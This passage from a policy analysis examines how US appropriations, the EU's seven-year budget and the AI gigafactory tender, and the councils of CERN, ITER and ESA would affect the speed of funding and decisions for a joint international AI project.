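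- Section 109 prevents programmes that normally pay out most of their money early in the year, including to foreign countries, from doing so.
- Section 110 tells agencies to take only "the most limited funding action" that keeps existing work going.

The House Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027 Section-by-Section Summary* treats all of these as standard clauses, so anyone planning a joint project should expect them in most years.

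Congress can write exceptions into the law, and some current ones resemble what an AI project would need. One lets the weather agency spend fast enough to keep a satellite system on its launch schedule. Another allows up to $2.85 billion for national security systems despite the ban on new starts. A third protects a contract to expand the electricity supply at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. The procedure can therefore accommodate a large, urgent purchase, but only if someone identifies it before Congress writes the law.

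A stopgap can also protect a project from a cut. The administration requested $77.5 million for ITER in fiscal 2027, with no cash contribution, down from $170.7 million in 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) reports that the House committee rejected the reduction. Until Congress decides, the stopgap continues ITER's funding at the higher rate.

For most programmes, the effects of stopgap funding are less welcome. GAO surveyed 74 defence acquisition programmes, and 36 reported effects on their schedules, such as late contracts or deliveries. Officials at a base in San Antonio said that a maintenance contract estimated at $579,000 cost $1,445,000 after the delay. In years when stopgaps lasted more than three months, the Department of Defense committed its money more slowly at first and then had to rush, which overloaded contracting offices and suppliers.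 GAO relied largely on what officials told it, and officials who want steadier budgets have a reason to stress the damage. GAO also did not choose a representative sample, so its survey does not give a reliable estimate of the share of all programmes affected.

Even without a stopgap, the regular budget is slow to cover a new need. Suppose one arises in December 2026. The first regular budget that could cover it is for fiscal 2028, which the president should send to Congress in February 2027. If Congress finishes it in late January 2028, as late in the fiscal year as it finished the energy budget for fiscal 2026, the decision takes about 13 months. A need that arises too late for that request has to wait for the following budget, and the decision takes about 25 months. That might be acceptable for a large data centre, but it is far too slow for buying chips.

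Congress can act faster through supplemental appropriations, which it can pass at any time of year. In 2020 it provided $8.3 billion to respond to the coronavirus 11 days after the White House asked for money. But in 2008 a supplemental appropriation for ITER took about six months and restored only a tenth of the original request. How quickly Congress passes a supplemental depends on whether members agree there is an emergency.

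### A computing bill that falls due in November

Suppose that a joint AI project orders $6 billion of computing capacity and the United States owes a third of the price, $2 billion, on 15 November 2026. The agency responsible had $1.2 billion for the project in fiscal 2026, and the president has requested $3 billion for 2027, but Congress has passed only the stopgap. The stopgap covers the 72 days from 1 October to 11 December. At last year's rate, spread evenly, it provides:

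$1.2 billion × 72 ÷ 365 ≈ $237 million

This sum is 12% of the bill, and the agency also has to pay the project's running costs from it. The president's larger request makes no difference until Congress enacts it. Even a $2 billion budget last year would have yielded only $395 million over the 72 days. If the project had received no money in 2026, the ban on new starts would reduce the sum to zero.

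The White House has reportedly suggested an extension to 31 March, which would raise the total available since October to about $600 million. If Congress passed the full budget that day, the American payment would be four and a half months late. If the supplier refused to start without it, chips that normally take six months to arrive would take ten and a half. On Epoch AI's trend, the frontier would advance about five points during the delay, or roughly one model generation.

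An exception in the stopgap would solve the problem, but the committee's text is dated 2 August, 15 weeks before the payment is due. The agency would therefore have needed to know the amount by July. An order that the council approved in September would have come too late, even though that was two months before the payment was due.

### Ways to have the money ready

Congress could avoid this outcome by providing money that lasts longer than a year. Multiyear money stays available for a fixed number of years, and no-year money stays available until the agency has spent it. In July 2025, for example, Congress gave the agency responsible for nuclear weapons $3.9 billion that it can use through fiscal 2029. An agency with money left over from such an appropriation could pay the November bill whether or not a stopgap was in force. But Congress would have to appropriate more than the project needed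 at first, and appropriators dislike leaving money idle.

Congress can also take back money that an agency has not yet obligated. ITER received $256 million from the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. The department had obligated all of it by the end of fiscal 2024, so ITER lost none of it when Congress rescinded every unobligated balance under that act in July 2025. A joint project would also have an incentive to sign contracts early, which could be expensive if better chips were about to appear.

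Advance appropriations, which Congress enacts in one year for use in a later one, suit payments whose dates and amounts are known. Congress used them for energy programmes in the 2021 infrastructure law. If it had approved $2 billion for the project this way in early 2026, the agency could have used the money from 1 October, six weeks before the payment was due. The drawback is that one Congress uses up part of the next one's budget. The protection is limited too, because the administration's request for fiscal 2027 would cancel $15.2 billion of the infrastructure law's unobligated energy money. The House committee's bill contains only $4.0 billion in total rescissions and offsets, so it cannot include the whole cancellation, but partners would have to watch that debate every year.

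Congress could go further by appropriating a project's whole cost up front. It normally does this for a Navy ship in the year the Navy orders it, so the shipyard does not depend on a new vote each year. Funding a data centre this way would remove the danger of stopping half way, but it would require a very large sum at once. A third of the estimated cost of OpenAI's Abilene site would be about $10 billion, more than the $8.25 billion that the Department of Energy's entire Office of Science received for fiscal 2026. Congress would also lose its easiest chance to stop a failing project, because most of the money would already be committed. It might still have to pay for cost increases later. The current stopgap allows up to $2.6 billion for such increases on ships that Congress funded in earlier years, including $324 million for an aircraft carrier programme dating from 2013.

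With a loan guarantee, the project would borrow the $2 billion and the United States would promise to repay the lender if the project could not. Congress would have to appropriate only the expected loss, as it has for such guarantees since 1990. If officials put that loss at 10%, the cost would be $200 million, which even the stopgap could cover if the guarantee programme had existed the year before. The Department of Energy has already guaranteed more than this, up to $12 billion in loans for two nuclear reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

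Vogtle's owners can repay their guaranteed loans by charging electricity customers, but a research project with no sales would have to repay its lenders from later government contributions. The expected loss would then approach the full price of the order, eliminating most of the saving. Guarantees therefore make sense mainly for a project that sells computing time or access to its models. Congress would also give up control over the eventual loss, as it learned when the solar manufacturer Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011 with a $535 million guaranteed loan.

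For a project with little revenue, the most practical arrangement is probably to fund scheduled instalments by advance appropriation and keep a smaller no-year reserve for unforeseen orders. Congress would want some control over the reserve, but it need not approve each payment beforehand. The current stopgap's exception for Los Alamos uses a milder control, allowing officials to spend first but requiring them to notify the appropriations committees within three days.

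## The EU's seven-year budget and the AI gigafactories

The European Union caps its spending for seven years at a time. Its programmes therefore avoid the yearly funding disputes that ITER faces in Congress, but little money is available for anything new until the next seven-year budget begins. In February 2025, with almost three years of the current budget left, the European Commission announced AI gigafactories, publicly supported sites for training and running very large models. Four-fifths of the EU money planned for them has to come from the next budget, which national leaders had still not agreed at the start of December 2026.

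### Ceilings, annual budgets and margins

The Multiannual Financial Framework (MFF) is the regulation that sets these caps. It limits spending in each broad category, such as research or agriculture, each year, as well as total payments. Ministers from all 27 member states must adopt it unanimously in the Council of the EU, and the European Parliament must consent. In practice, presidents and prime ministers first settle the figures in the European Council, so any one of them can delay the whole budget.

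Within these ceilings, the EU adopts a budget every year. This is easier because it needs approval only from Parliament and a qualified majority of governments (at least 15 countries with 65% of the population). Negotiators reached a deal on the 2026 budget on 15 November 2025, and ministers adopted it nine days later, according to era.gv.at's *Council adopts EU budget for 2026* (2025). The budget allows €192.8 billion in commitments, which are legally binding promises to spend, often over several years. It also allows €190.1 billion in payments, the cash that falls due in 2026 on new and old promises.

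If the EU has no annual budget, it can spend a twelfth of the previous year's amount each month, much as US agencies do under a continuing resolution. If governments fail to agree on a new MFF, the ceilings from the old one's final year stay in force. However, the laws behind most spending programmes expire with the MFF, so after a long delay the EU could be allowed to spend money but have few programmes to spend it on.

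The Commission estimates that about 90% of the current MFF was assigned to fixed purposes from the start. The margin left under the ceilings for 2026 was €715.7 million, according to the Council of the EU's *Economic and Financial Affairs Council (Budget), 14 November 2025* (2025). That is 0.4% of the year's commitments and less than the EU is offering the gigafactories in their first phase.

The EU can also spend above the ceilings through special instruments, which are reserves for purposes such as disaster relief. One of them, the Flexibility Instrument, can cover almost any unforeseen need. In a statement that the Council of the EU (2025) published with the 2026 budget, Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden insisted on keeping these reserves "only for genuinely unforeseen circumstances". A data centre that a joint AI project had planned for two years would be unlikely to qualify.

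### The revision of 2023–24

When the margins and reserves are too small, governments can change the MFF itself, but they need unanimity again. They last changed it after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

| Date | Step | Days since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2023 | The Commission proposes more money for Ukraine, migration, interest costs and strategic technologies | 0 |
| 15 December 2023 | Leaders of 26 countries agree, but Hungary refuses | 178 |
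| 1 February 2024 | All 27 leaders agree | 226 |
| 27 February 2024 | Parliament consents | 252 |
| 29 February 2024 | The Council adopts the revision | 254 |

Hungary's veto, the best-remembered part of this episode, accounts for only 48 of the 254 days. The other governments had needed almost six months to agree among themselves. The legal formalities took only four weeks, from the leaders' deal to the finished regulation.

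The Commission had asked for €10 billion for a platform to support strategic technologies, including digital ones. The leaders granted €1.5 billion and gave all of it to defence research. Ukraine's needs were urgent and widely accepted, so governments that wanted to limit total spending cut other items instead. A request for AI funding in the middle of an MFF would risk similar cuts, even if every government thought the project worthwhile.

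### The 2028–34 negotiations

In July 2025 the Commission proposed a seven-year budget (MFF) of nearly €2 trillion for 2028–34. It would merge 52 spending programmes into 16, making it easier to move money between them. Farm and regional funds would go into a single plan for each country, with part of the money held back for later needs. A competitiveness fund of about €409 billion would cover research, digital technology, defence and clean industry. The Commission also wanted permission to lend governments up to about €400 billion in a severe crisis.

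Flexibility has opponents because nobody can count on money that has no fixed destination. Wahl (2026), in *Deliberations on the New EU Long-Term Budget*, describes how the European Parliament and the countries that gain most from farm and regional funds have defended those budgets against the shift towards competitiveness. BSt Europe's *The Devil is in the Budget* (2026) identifies five disputes, over the budget's size, its priorities, its structure, the conditions attached to payments, and the revenue to fund it.

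The talks have moved slowly. The leaders' March 2026 conclusions did not address the MFF (Agence Europe, *MFF 2028-2034*, 2026). In June they talked for nearly three hours and produced two short paragraphs (Bonini, *Multi-annual budget*, 2026). Agence Europe's *Issue of own resources emerges as one of key sticking points* (2026) reports that they did come close to consensus on finishing the talks by the end of the year.

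In November António Costa, the president of the European Council, offered a compromise of €1.78 trillion. It cut the Commission's total by 10% and spending outside the EU by 21%, according to The New Union Post's *Costa's 2028-2034 MFF nego box further cuts Global Europe* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders fail to agree on seven-year budget* (2026) reports that leaders ended talks without a deal on 27 November, after more than 12 hours. Spain and Italy wanted more for farming and poorer regions. Germany and Sweden wanted a smaller budget with more emphasis on defence. President Macron of France called the proposed cuts a "strategic mistake".

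Leaders will try again on 17 and 18 December. Macron has said he could not conclude a deal after 31 December because of France's presidential election, but the Italian and Dutch prime ministers do not feel bound by that date. A deal this year is in serious doubt, according to Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026).

A failed summit is normal at this stage. In February 2020, leaders met for more than 27 hours without agreeing on the current seven-year budget (Euronews, 2020). They reached a deal five months later. The budget was adopted 31 months after the Commission first proposed it and two weeks before it was due to start. Talks on the next budget will have lasted 17 months when leaders meet in December.

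The obstacle is disagreement over who pays and who benefits, so more meetings would not have helped much. Costa had planned the extra November summit since January (Agence Europe, *António Costa plans extraordinary European summit in late November*, 2026), and the leaders used it to repeat their positions.

### From the announcement to the tender

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the gigafactories at an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. An informal call for ideas later that year drew 76 proposals from 16 countries, far more than the four or five sites then planned. Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects*, from November 2025, reported that the formal call was expected by the end of the year, once the legal framework was ready. The call came seven months later than expected.

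| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 February 2025 | Announcement in Paris |
| 16 January 2026 | Regulation 2026/150 provides the legal basis |
| 30 July 2026 | The tender opens |
| 12 November 2026 | Original deadline for all bids |
| 3 December 2026 | New deadline for the three large sites |
| 4 February 2027 | New deadline for the four medium-sized sites |
| Mid-2028 | Target for the start of operation |

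The regulation extended the mandate of the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the body through which the EU and participating countries buy and run shared supercomputers. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the regulation offered two ways of supporting the sites, one of which was a direct contribution. The tender uses the other, in which private groups will build and own the gigafactories and public authorities will promise to buy computing time from them.

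The tender came 534 days after the announcement. In that time, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released 21 models that beat their developer's previous best on Epoch AI's index. By the stricter five-point test, there were three new model generations, and at the trend rate the frontier rose about 20 points. xAI began clearing land for Colossus 2 about two weeks after von der Leyen's speech, and the site passed one gigawatt before EuroHPC JU invited bids.

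### One billion euros now, four billion later

Press reports often describe the gigafactories as a €30 billion programme. Alina Maria Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026) splits this into €20 billion from companies and €10 billion from EU and national budgets. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) gives the EU's own share and divides it into two phases.

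| | Four medium-sized sites | Three large sites | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: EU money from the current MFF | €400 million | €600 million | €1 billion |
| Phase 2: EU money if the next MFF provides it | Up to €1.6 billion | Up to €2.4 billion | Up to €4 billion |
| Minimum chips per site in phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 in total |
| Minimum chips per site after phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 in total |

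The EU has committed €1 billion so far. Participating countries must at least match every euro, which brings the firm public money to €2 billion and the possible total to €10 billion.

The sites may not receive even these sums in full, because the EU will pay no more than 17% of what a consortium spends on computing equipment. A large site would have to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment to collect the maximum of €1 billion:

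€1 billion ÷ 0.17 ≈ €5.9 billion

EuroHPC JU puts the total cost of a gigafactory at €4–5 billion or more, so a consortium that built near the minimum would receive less than the maximum.

A winning consortium has up to 18 months to set up its site. Public payments begin only once the site has passed a technical audit and is ready to operate, and they continue for five years. The current MFF ends in December 2027 but can support sites that open in 2028, because the EU commits the money under that framework and pays it out later, until about 2033. A joint AI project could protect a long contract from a change of budget in the same way, if it signed before the budget period ended.

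The published figures of 25,000, 40,000, 75,000 and 100,000 chips are all correct, but they refer to different phases and sizes of site. The often-repeated promise of "three to four times" the power of Europe's best AI supercomputer applies only after phase 2. That supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, has the power of about 24,000 H100 chips, so a medium-sized site would open at roughly the same level. All the figures are in H100-equivalents, so the number of actual chips could be much smaller.

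These are minimums, and bidders may build more, but they would not receive more EU money for it. The minimums are low by the standards of private developers. All seven sites together would start with 220,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than the 276,000 that Anthropic rents at Colossus 1. After phase 2 the seven would have 600,000, a little over half of what the largest single site had in July 2026. A joint AI project could not train a frontier model at one of these sites unless the consortium built far more than the minimum. Public authorities would also buy only a share of the computing time, although the operators must try to make room for very large training runs.

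### What caused the delays

The EU budget has so far limited the size of the AI gigafactory programme more than it has delayed it. Waiting for a legal basis took 11 of the 17.5 months between announcement and tender, because governments had to agree to widen EuroHPC JU's mandate.

The next six and a half months went partly to national budget commitments and partly to the tender itself, but the dates do not show how much time each took. Before the tender could open, national authorities had to sign a joint procurement agreement that included a financial commitment from each of them, and EuroHPC JU had to write a specification of more than 130 pages.

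On 5 November EuroHPC JU announced, in its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), that it was extending the deadline for the medium-sized sites to let all member states complete their budget procedures and submit financial commitments. The deadline is now 12 weeks later than originally planned. Agence Europe had named Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain as the participating countries. The Nordic-Baltic group that Alina Maria Stan describes plans sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, and the extra time may help such countries join.

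Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that the earlier three-week extension, to 3 December, followed a lack of bids. That is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since the original deadline was still three weeks away and companies tend to submit large bids at the last moment. Under the November notice, bidders also had to recreate any draft or submitted tender in the system, so an early count would have meant little. The number of bids for the large sites, due on 3 December, will be much better evidence.

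Bidders have reasons to hesitate. They must finance construction themselves and find other customers for most of the capacity. They must also present a binding plan for reaching full size, although the EU cannot yet promise its share of phase 2. The period allowed for the expansion begins only when that money arrives, but a consortium must secure enough land and power beforehand. According to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026), a representative of German business in Portugal named bureaucracy as investors' main concern.

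State aid rules, which restrict subsidies to companies, shaped the tender but did not visibly delay it. A subsidy legally counts as state aid only if the decision to grant it is attributable to a government. EuroHPC JU gives member states no part in choosing the winners, partly to support the "non-imputability of the State" and so reduce the legal risk. Governments therefore put money into a competition whose outcome they cannot influence.

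Andrei Stan (2026), in *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație*, reports a target of operation by mid-2028, which now looks difficult for the medium-sized sites. Even if EuroHPC JU signed contracts on the day bids close, the permitted 18 months would run until August 2028, and it has to evaluate the bids first. A consortium could build faster, as private developers have, but the tender does not require it.

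The next MFF could delay the expansion if governments agree on it too late. If leaders agree by early 2027, the money could be available in January 2028, before most sites have opened. Even an agreement in December 2027 might be early enough. Governments adopted the current MFF in December 2020, and the laws for its main research and digital programmes followed in April 2021. On a similar schedule, the money would be available by spring 2028, in time for a site that opens that summer. Bidders, however, must decide now how much to invest, so the agreement is already late for them.

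### The pandemic recovery fund

EU governments can agree on large sums much faster than this. On 27 May 2020 the Commission proposed to borrow €750 billion (in 2018 prices) to help countries recover from the pandemic. Leaders accepted the plan in 55 days, but the first payments from the main part of the fund came more than a year later.

| Date | Step | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
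| 27 May 2020 | The Commission proposes the fund | – |
| 21 July 2020 | Leaders agree | 55 |
| 14 December 2020 | The Council adopts the decision that permits the borrowing | 146 |
| 1 June 2021 | The decision takes effect after all 27 countries have ratified it | 169 |
| 3 August 2021 | Belgium, Luxembourg and Portugal receive the first payments | 63 |

Leaders reached political agreement quickly for several reasons. Every country was in recession at the same time, and none could easily blame another for it. Germany, which had long opposed joint borrowing on this scale, joined France in proposing a €500 billion fund on 18 May. Because the money was borrowed, nobody had to give up existing farm or regional funds to pay for it. Leaders also settled the 2021–27 MFF at the same summit, after two years of talks, so they could trade concessions between the budget and the fund. Austria, Denmark,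 the Netherlands and Sweden secured larger rebates on their budget contributions and a cut in grants from €500 billion to €390 billion.

Almost nine-tenths of the 433 days came after the leaders agreed. Negotiations with Parliament took up the autumn, and then Hungary and Poland blocked the package for over three weeks because it tied payments to the rule of law. Ratification took longest. To repay such large debts, the EU needed a higher limit on what it may demand from governments, and the treaties require every country to approve that change by its own constitutional procedure. Germany's constitutional court suspended ratification there for several weeks while it considered a legal challenge. In the last 63 days the Commission sold its first bonds and the Council approved the first national spending plans.

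Governments did not have to delay projects until the fund's money arrived, because they could charge it for measures they had started as early as February 2020. A joint AI project could similarly reimburse members for orders they place on its behalf before its own money is available. The member that paid first would bear the risk, and only a government with good credit and a strong interest in the project would accept it.

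The EU provided money sooner when it relied on guarantees from member states. In April 2020 the Commission proposed SURE, a scheme of up to €100 billion in loans to help governments subsidise wages. Member states backed it with €25 billion in guarantees, so the EU did not need a new limit on its revenue. The first loans went out 208 days after the proposal, but most of the time after adoption was spent waiting for every country to sign its guarantee.

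The higher borrowing limit of 2020 was only for the recovery fund, but the EU also keeps permanent headroom between what it may demand from governments and what it plans to spend. In 2025 it used that headroom to back €150 billion in defence loans, and the Council adopted the scheme 69 days after the Commission proposed it. The scheme needed only a qualified majority of governments, with no ratification by national parliaments. Loans suit purchases that governments would make anyway, such as weapons, because each government repays its own loan. For a shared data centre, members would first have to agree how much each of them owes. If they settled that when they founded the project, and their parliaments ratified a borrowing limit at the same time, a later order for chips would not have to wait for ratification.

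## Research councils: CERN, ITER and the European Space Agency

A joint AI project would have to take its largest decisions to a council of member states, even with its money secured. CERN, ITER and the European Space Agency (ESA) all work this way. Their councils meet a few times a year and can hold extra sessions in an emergency. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, CERN's council met within 12 days, but CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia ended only in November 2024.

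### Calendars, papers and committees

The table combines formal rules with normal practice. The formal rules come from CERN's council rules (2023), the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) and ESA's *Convention Rules*.

| | CERN | ITER | ESA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meetings | Four a year (the rules require one) | Two a year, in June and November | About four a year (the rules require two) |
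| Deadline for papers | 14 days before, or 7 if the decision cannot wait | None in the agreement | 14 days before |
| Main committees that review proposals first | Finance; Scientific Policy | Management Advisory; Science and Technology Advisory | Administrative and Finance; Industrial Policy; programme boards |
| Who can call a special session | The president or five member states | The council, if a member or the director-general asks | The chair, alone or at the request of three member states |
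| Notice for a special session | 10 days, which the president can waive in extreme urgency | None in the agreement | Papers 10 days before |
| Written votes | No; members must attend to vote and cannot use proxies | The agreement does not mention them | The rules do not mention them |

Two weeks is a common deadline for papers. Under its rules, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory also aims for 14 days (EMBL, 2021).

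CERN's council tries to set its meeting dates two years ahead. The agenda for its 210th session, in December 2022, already included the timetable for 2024 (CERN, 2022). The council held its 225th session in December 2025 (CERN, 2025). Quarterly meetings account for only 12 of the 15 sessions over those three years, so the council has probably held about one extra session a year.

The waiting times below, in months, are the deadline for papers plus half the interval between meetings. The ITER figures assume that it also requires papers two weeks ahead.

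| Council | Interval between meetings | Average wait | Longest wait | Average if it takes two meetings | Longest if it takes two meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| ESA | 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| ITER | 5 and 7, alternately | 3.6 | 7.5 | 9.4 | 12.5 |

When CERN's Finance Committee opposes a proposal that needs its recommendation, the council will probably need a second meeting to decide. At the first meeting, the council discusses the proposal without voting and sends it back to the management or the committee. The council can overrule the committee only after the committee has considered the proposal a second time. This gives the members' finance experts a strong position without a permanent veto, but it delays the decision by about three months.

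CERN's council makes most decisions by simple majority. The budget needs two-thirds of the members voting, and a new programme needs two-thirds of all members. Only admitting a new member and changing the founding convention require unanimity, although the council may choose to seek consensus on other important matters. ITER requires unanimity much more often, including for the project's total budget and any change in how members share the cost.

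One of ESA's rules would be awkward for an AI project. Once its council has accepted or rejected a proposal, nobody can reopen it for 12 months without the majority required for the original decision. The rule stops a losing minority from raising the same matter at every meeting, but in AI the facts behind a decision could change two or three times within a year.

### ESA's ministerial meetings

ESA's largest funding decisions wait much longer than three months. Members must contribute to its science programme and basic costs, but they choose which of the other programmes to join and how much to pay. They make most of these pledges at council meetings attended by ministers. The last three, in November 2019, 2022 and 2025, raised €14.4 billion, €16.9 billion and €22.1 billion. The meetings in 2012, 2014 and 2016 were only two years apart.

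Ministerial meetings are three years apart and papers are due two weeks before each one, so a decision on an unexpected request for money would take 18.5 months on average and up to 36.5 months. At the recent rate, six or seven generations of AI models would appear between meetings.

ESA's rules set no interval for ministerial meetings, so its members could hold them more often. But ministers need time to obtain money from their own treasuries, and they can trade support for one programme against support for another only when they are considering many programmes at once. Annual meetings might bring smaller pledges.

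### CERN's break with Russia

Russia was an observer at CERN, never a member, so it could attend parts of council meetings but not vote. Under a cooperation agreement, hundreds of Russian scientists worked on CERN's experiments.

| Date | Step | Days since the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2022 | Russia invades Ukraine | 0 |
| 8 March 2022 | A special session suspends Russia's observer status and rules out new collaborations | 12 |
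| 25 March 2022 | An ordinary session adds further restrictions, including on joint events, and applies them to Belarus | 29 |
| June 2022 | The council declares that it intends to end the agreements with both countries when they expire in 2024 | About 113 |
| December 2023 | The council confirms that it will end them | About 660 |
| 30 November 2024 | The agreement with Russia ends | 1,010 |

The council was due to meet in late March anyway, so the special session brought the first decision forward by 17 days. Twelve days is also close to the ten days' notice that CERN's current rules require unless the president waives it. The difference could be larger for an AI project. If engineers discovered a problem early in a two-month training run, a council that could meet in 12 days could act with most of the run still left, whereas one that relied on CERN's ordinary calendar would, on average,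 take up the matter as the run ended.

Earlier meetings would not have shortened the remaining 998 days by much. Members disagreed about how far to punish individual scientists for their government's war, and the experiments needed time to replace Russian staff and equipment. The council compromised by letting the agreements run to the end of their five-year terms. The agreements renewed automatically unless CERN gave six months' notice. Since the one with Belarus expired on 27 June 2024, the council had to act by late December 2023, and it did so at its last ordinary session before then.

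The compromise was also incomplete, because CERN kept its separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an intergovernmental laboratory near Moscow whose scientists could continue to take part.

The war also drove up CERN's costs. European electricity prices peaked in August 2022, and that autumn CERN decided to shut down its accelerators two weeks early to save power. On 22 June 2023, the council was still considering a request for extra contributions to offset inflation and electricity prices, according to the agenda from CERN (2023). An AI project with no reserve might have to cut its training runs while members discussed who should pay.

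### ESA and the ExoMars rover

ESA had a harder deadline, because Earth and Mars are well placed for a flight between them only about every 26 months. ESA's Mars rover, Rosalind Franklin, was nearly ready for a September 2022 launch on a Russian rocket, with a Russian platform to land it.

| Date | Step | Days since the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2022 | After a meeting with member states, ESA calls a launch in 2022 "very unlikely" | 4 |
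| 17 March 2022 | The council unanimously suspends the cooperation and orders a rapid study of alternatives | 21 |
| 12 July 2022 | ESA announces that it is ending the cooperation on the mission | 138 |
| 23 November 2022 | Ministers agree to fund a European replacement for the Russian lander | 272 |
| 9 April 2024 | ESA signs a €522 million contract to restart work | 775 |

The council suspended the mission at a regular meeting six months before the planned launch, early enough to avoid shipping the rover to the launch site in Kazakhstan. Agreement was easy because sanctions had made the original plan almost impossible and suspension required no new money.

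Finding a replacement took longer because ESA needed a technical study before it could ask ministers for funds. Fortunately, a ministerial meeting was due nine months after the invasion. If Russia had invaded in December 2022, just after that meeting, the next scheduled one would have been almost three years away. ESA could have called a special session within weeks, but national delegates could not have pledged hundreds of millions of euros that their treasuries had not approved.

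After the ministers agreed, another 503 days passed before the contract. ESA had to redesign the mission and arrange American contributions, including a launch. ESA aimed to launch the rover in 2028, six years late. Most of that delay was engineering time, since a new lander could not have been ready for the next launch opportunity, in 2024, even with funding available in March 2022.

Russia remains in ITER despite the EU's sanctions, as Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes. CERN and ESA could end their cooperation with Russia because it was an outside partner. In ITER, Russia is one of seven members, builds parts of the reactor, and can block any decision that requires unanimity. The ITER Agreement has an article on withdrawal but none on expulsion. CERN's members can expel a state that fails to meet its obligations if two-thirds of them vote to do so. The founders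 of a joint AI project would need to agree on rules for expulsion beforehand, because a member facing expulsion would be unlikely to agree to a new rule permitting it.

### ITER's new schedule

In November 2021, engineers testing part of ITER's thermal shield, which insulates its very cold magnets, found a leak. Corrosion had cracked the cooling pipes. Sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the fusion fuel, also had edges that deviated from the design and would have been hard to weld together. In January 2022, the French nuclear regulator refused to let ITER begin that welding.

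| Date | Step | Months since the leak |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Engineers find the leak | 0 |
| November 2022 | ITER announces the defects and says that repairs will affect the schedule | 12 |
| June 2024 | The director-general proposes a new schedule and budget, called Baseline 2024 | 31 |
| November 2024 | The council endorses the "overall approach" but asks for lower risks and costs | 36 |
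| June 2025 | The council reviews a plan divided into phases, and work continues under the first, which lasts until the end of 2028 | 43 |

The council met four times in the 31 months before the proposal, so its meeting schedule explains little of that time. Nobody had a complete plan to put before it. ITER first had to find the causes of the defects and decide how to repair them. Its director-general, Bernard Bigot, died in May 2022, and his successor, Pietro Barabaschi, started that October. Planners also had to account for pandemic delays and a switch from beryllium to tungsten for the reactor's inner wall, which the Congressional Research Service says added about $1 billion. EU auditors had expected the new baseline in the first quarter of 2023, according to Science|Business, so it was more than a year late even by that estimate.

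ITER's proposed new baseline delayed full fusion operation by four years, to 2039, and added about €5 billion to the cost, a figure still under review when the Polish fusion institute IFPiLM published *ITER's new project baseline*. In June 2024 the ITER Council sent the plan for further evaluation (ITER, 2024), and the members analysed it during the five months before their next meeting. They supported the approach in November 2024, according to ITER's press release, but neither that release nor those of June 2025, November 2025 and June 2026 report approval of the total cost.

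ITER has been able to work without that approval because the total budget and the annual budget follow different rules. All seven members must agree on the total. If they can't reach consensus on the annual budget, they can vote, with each member's weight reflecting its contribution. In November 2024 the council approved a 2025 budget that already followed the proposed baseline. The repairs had begun well before the proposal. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that by July 2026 workers had installed the sixth of the nine sections of the reactor's core, almost six months ahead of the new schedule.

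A joint AI project could use the same method, approving one phase at a time while members argue about the final cost. This suits work that can stop after a phase and still be useful, such as a data centre that opens one building at a time. The weakness is that nobody has promised to pay for the later phases. Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER* reports a warning from EU auditors that ITER's revised plan extends the project from 2042 to 2059 and that Europe's ITER agency has not properly tracked the resulting legal and financial risks. The ITER Agreement runs for 35 years from October 2007, so members will have to extend it to complete the plan. The EU, which pays almost half the construction costs, will also need to find its share in budgets it has not yet adopted.

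ITER's previous revision shows how long approval can take after a council has voted. ITER's council approved a new schedule on 16 June 2016, but members still had to approve it at home, in some cases through their budget authorities, Nuclear Engineering International reported. A summary of a 2017 council meeting, published by PPPL, the Princeton fusion laboratory, lists approval of the costs among the difficulties members were still trying to overcome. The EU authorised the European Commission to give formal approval only on 12 April 2018, 22 months after the vote, according to Fusion for Energy's *The EU Council mandates the Commission to formally approve the new ITER* (2018). A special session of ITER's council could not have sped up the EU's own procedure.

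### Written votes and silence procedures

A council can avoid waiting for a meeting if its members vote by correspondence. In an ordinary written procedure, each government sends in its vote by a deadline. In a silence procedure, a proposal passes unless someone objects in time. Some organisations reserve voting by correspondence for emergencies. Under the rules of the International Renewable Energy Agency, for example, its assembly can act by email or proxy letter "in extraordinary circumstances".

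The Council of the EU relied on written votes in the spring of 2020, when ministers could not travel. They could meet by video, but those conferences did not count as formal meetings and could not adopt laws. Normally, all governments had to agree to use a written vote, even on a measure that needed only a qualified majority. On 23 March 2020 the Council relaxed this rule for a month, and it later extended the change several times. National ambassadors could choose a written vote by the same majority that the measure required, so a government that was going to lose could no longer insist on waiting for a meeting.

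A week later, on 30 March, the Council adopted the Coronavirus Response Investment Initiative by written vote, letting countries redirect about €37 billion to health care, businesses and jobs. The Commission had proposed it on 13 March, so adoption took 17 days, including a vote in the European Parliament. It passed quickly in good part because the money came from regional funds that governments already expected to receive, and every government wanted to spend it sooner. The recovery fund was more contentious, and to settle it leaders had to meet in person that July and bargain for four days and nights.

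Silence procedures are riskier because one objection is enough to stop a proposal. Suppose that each member has a 2% chance of objecting, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 27 members objects is:

1 − 0.98²⁷ ≈ 42%

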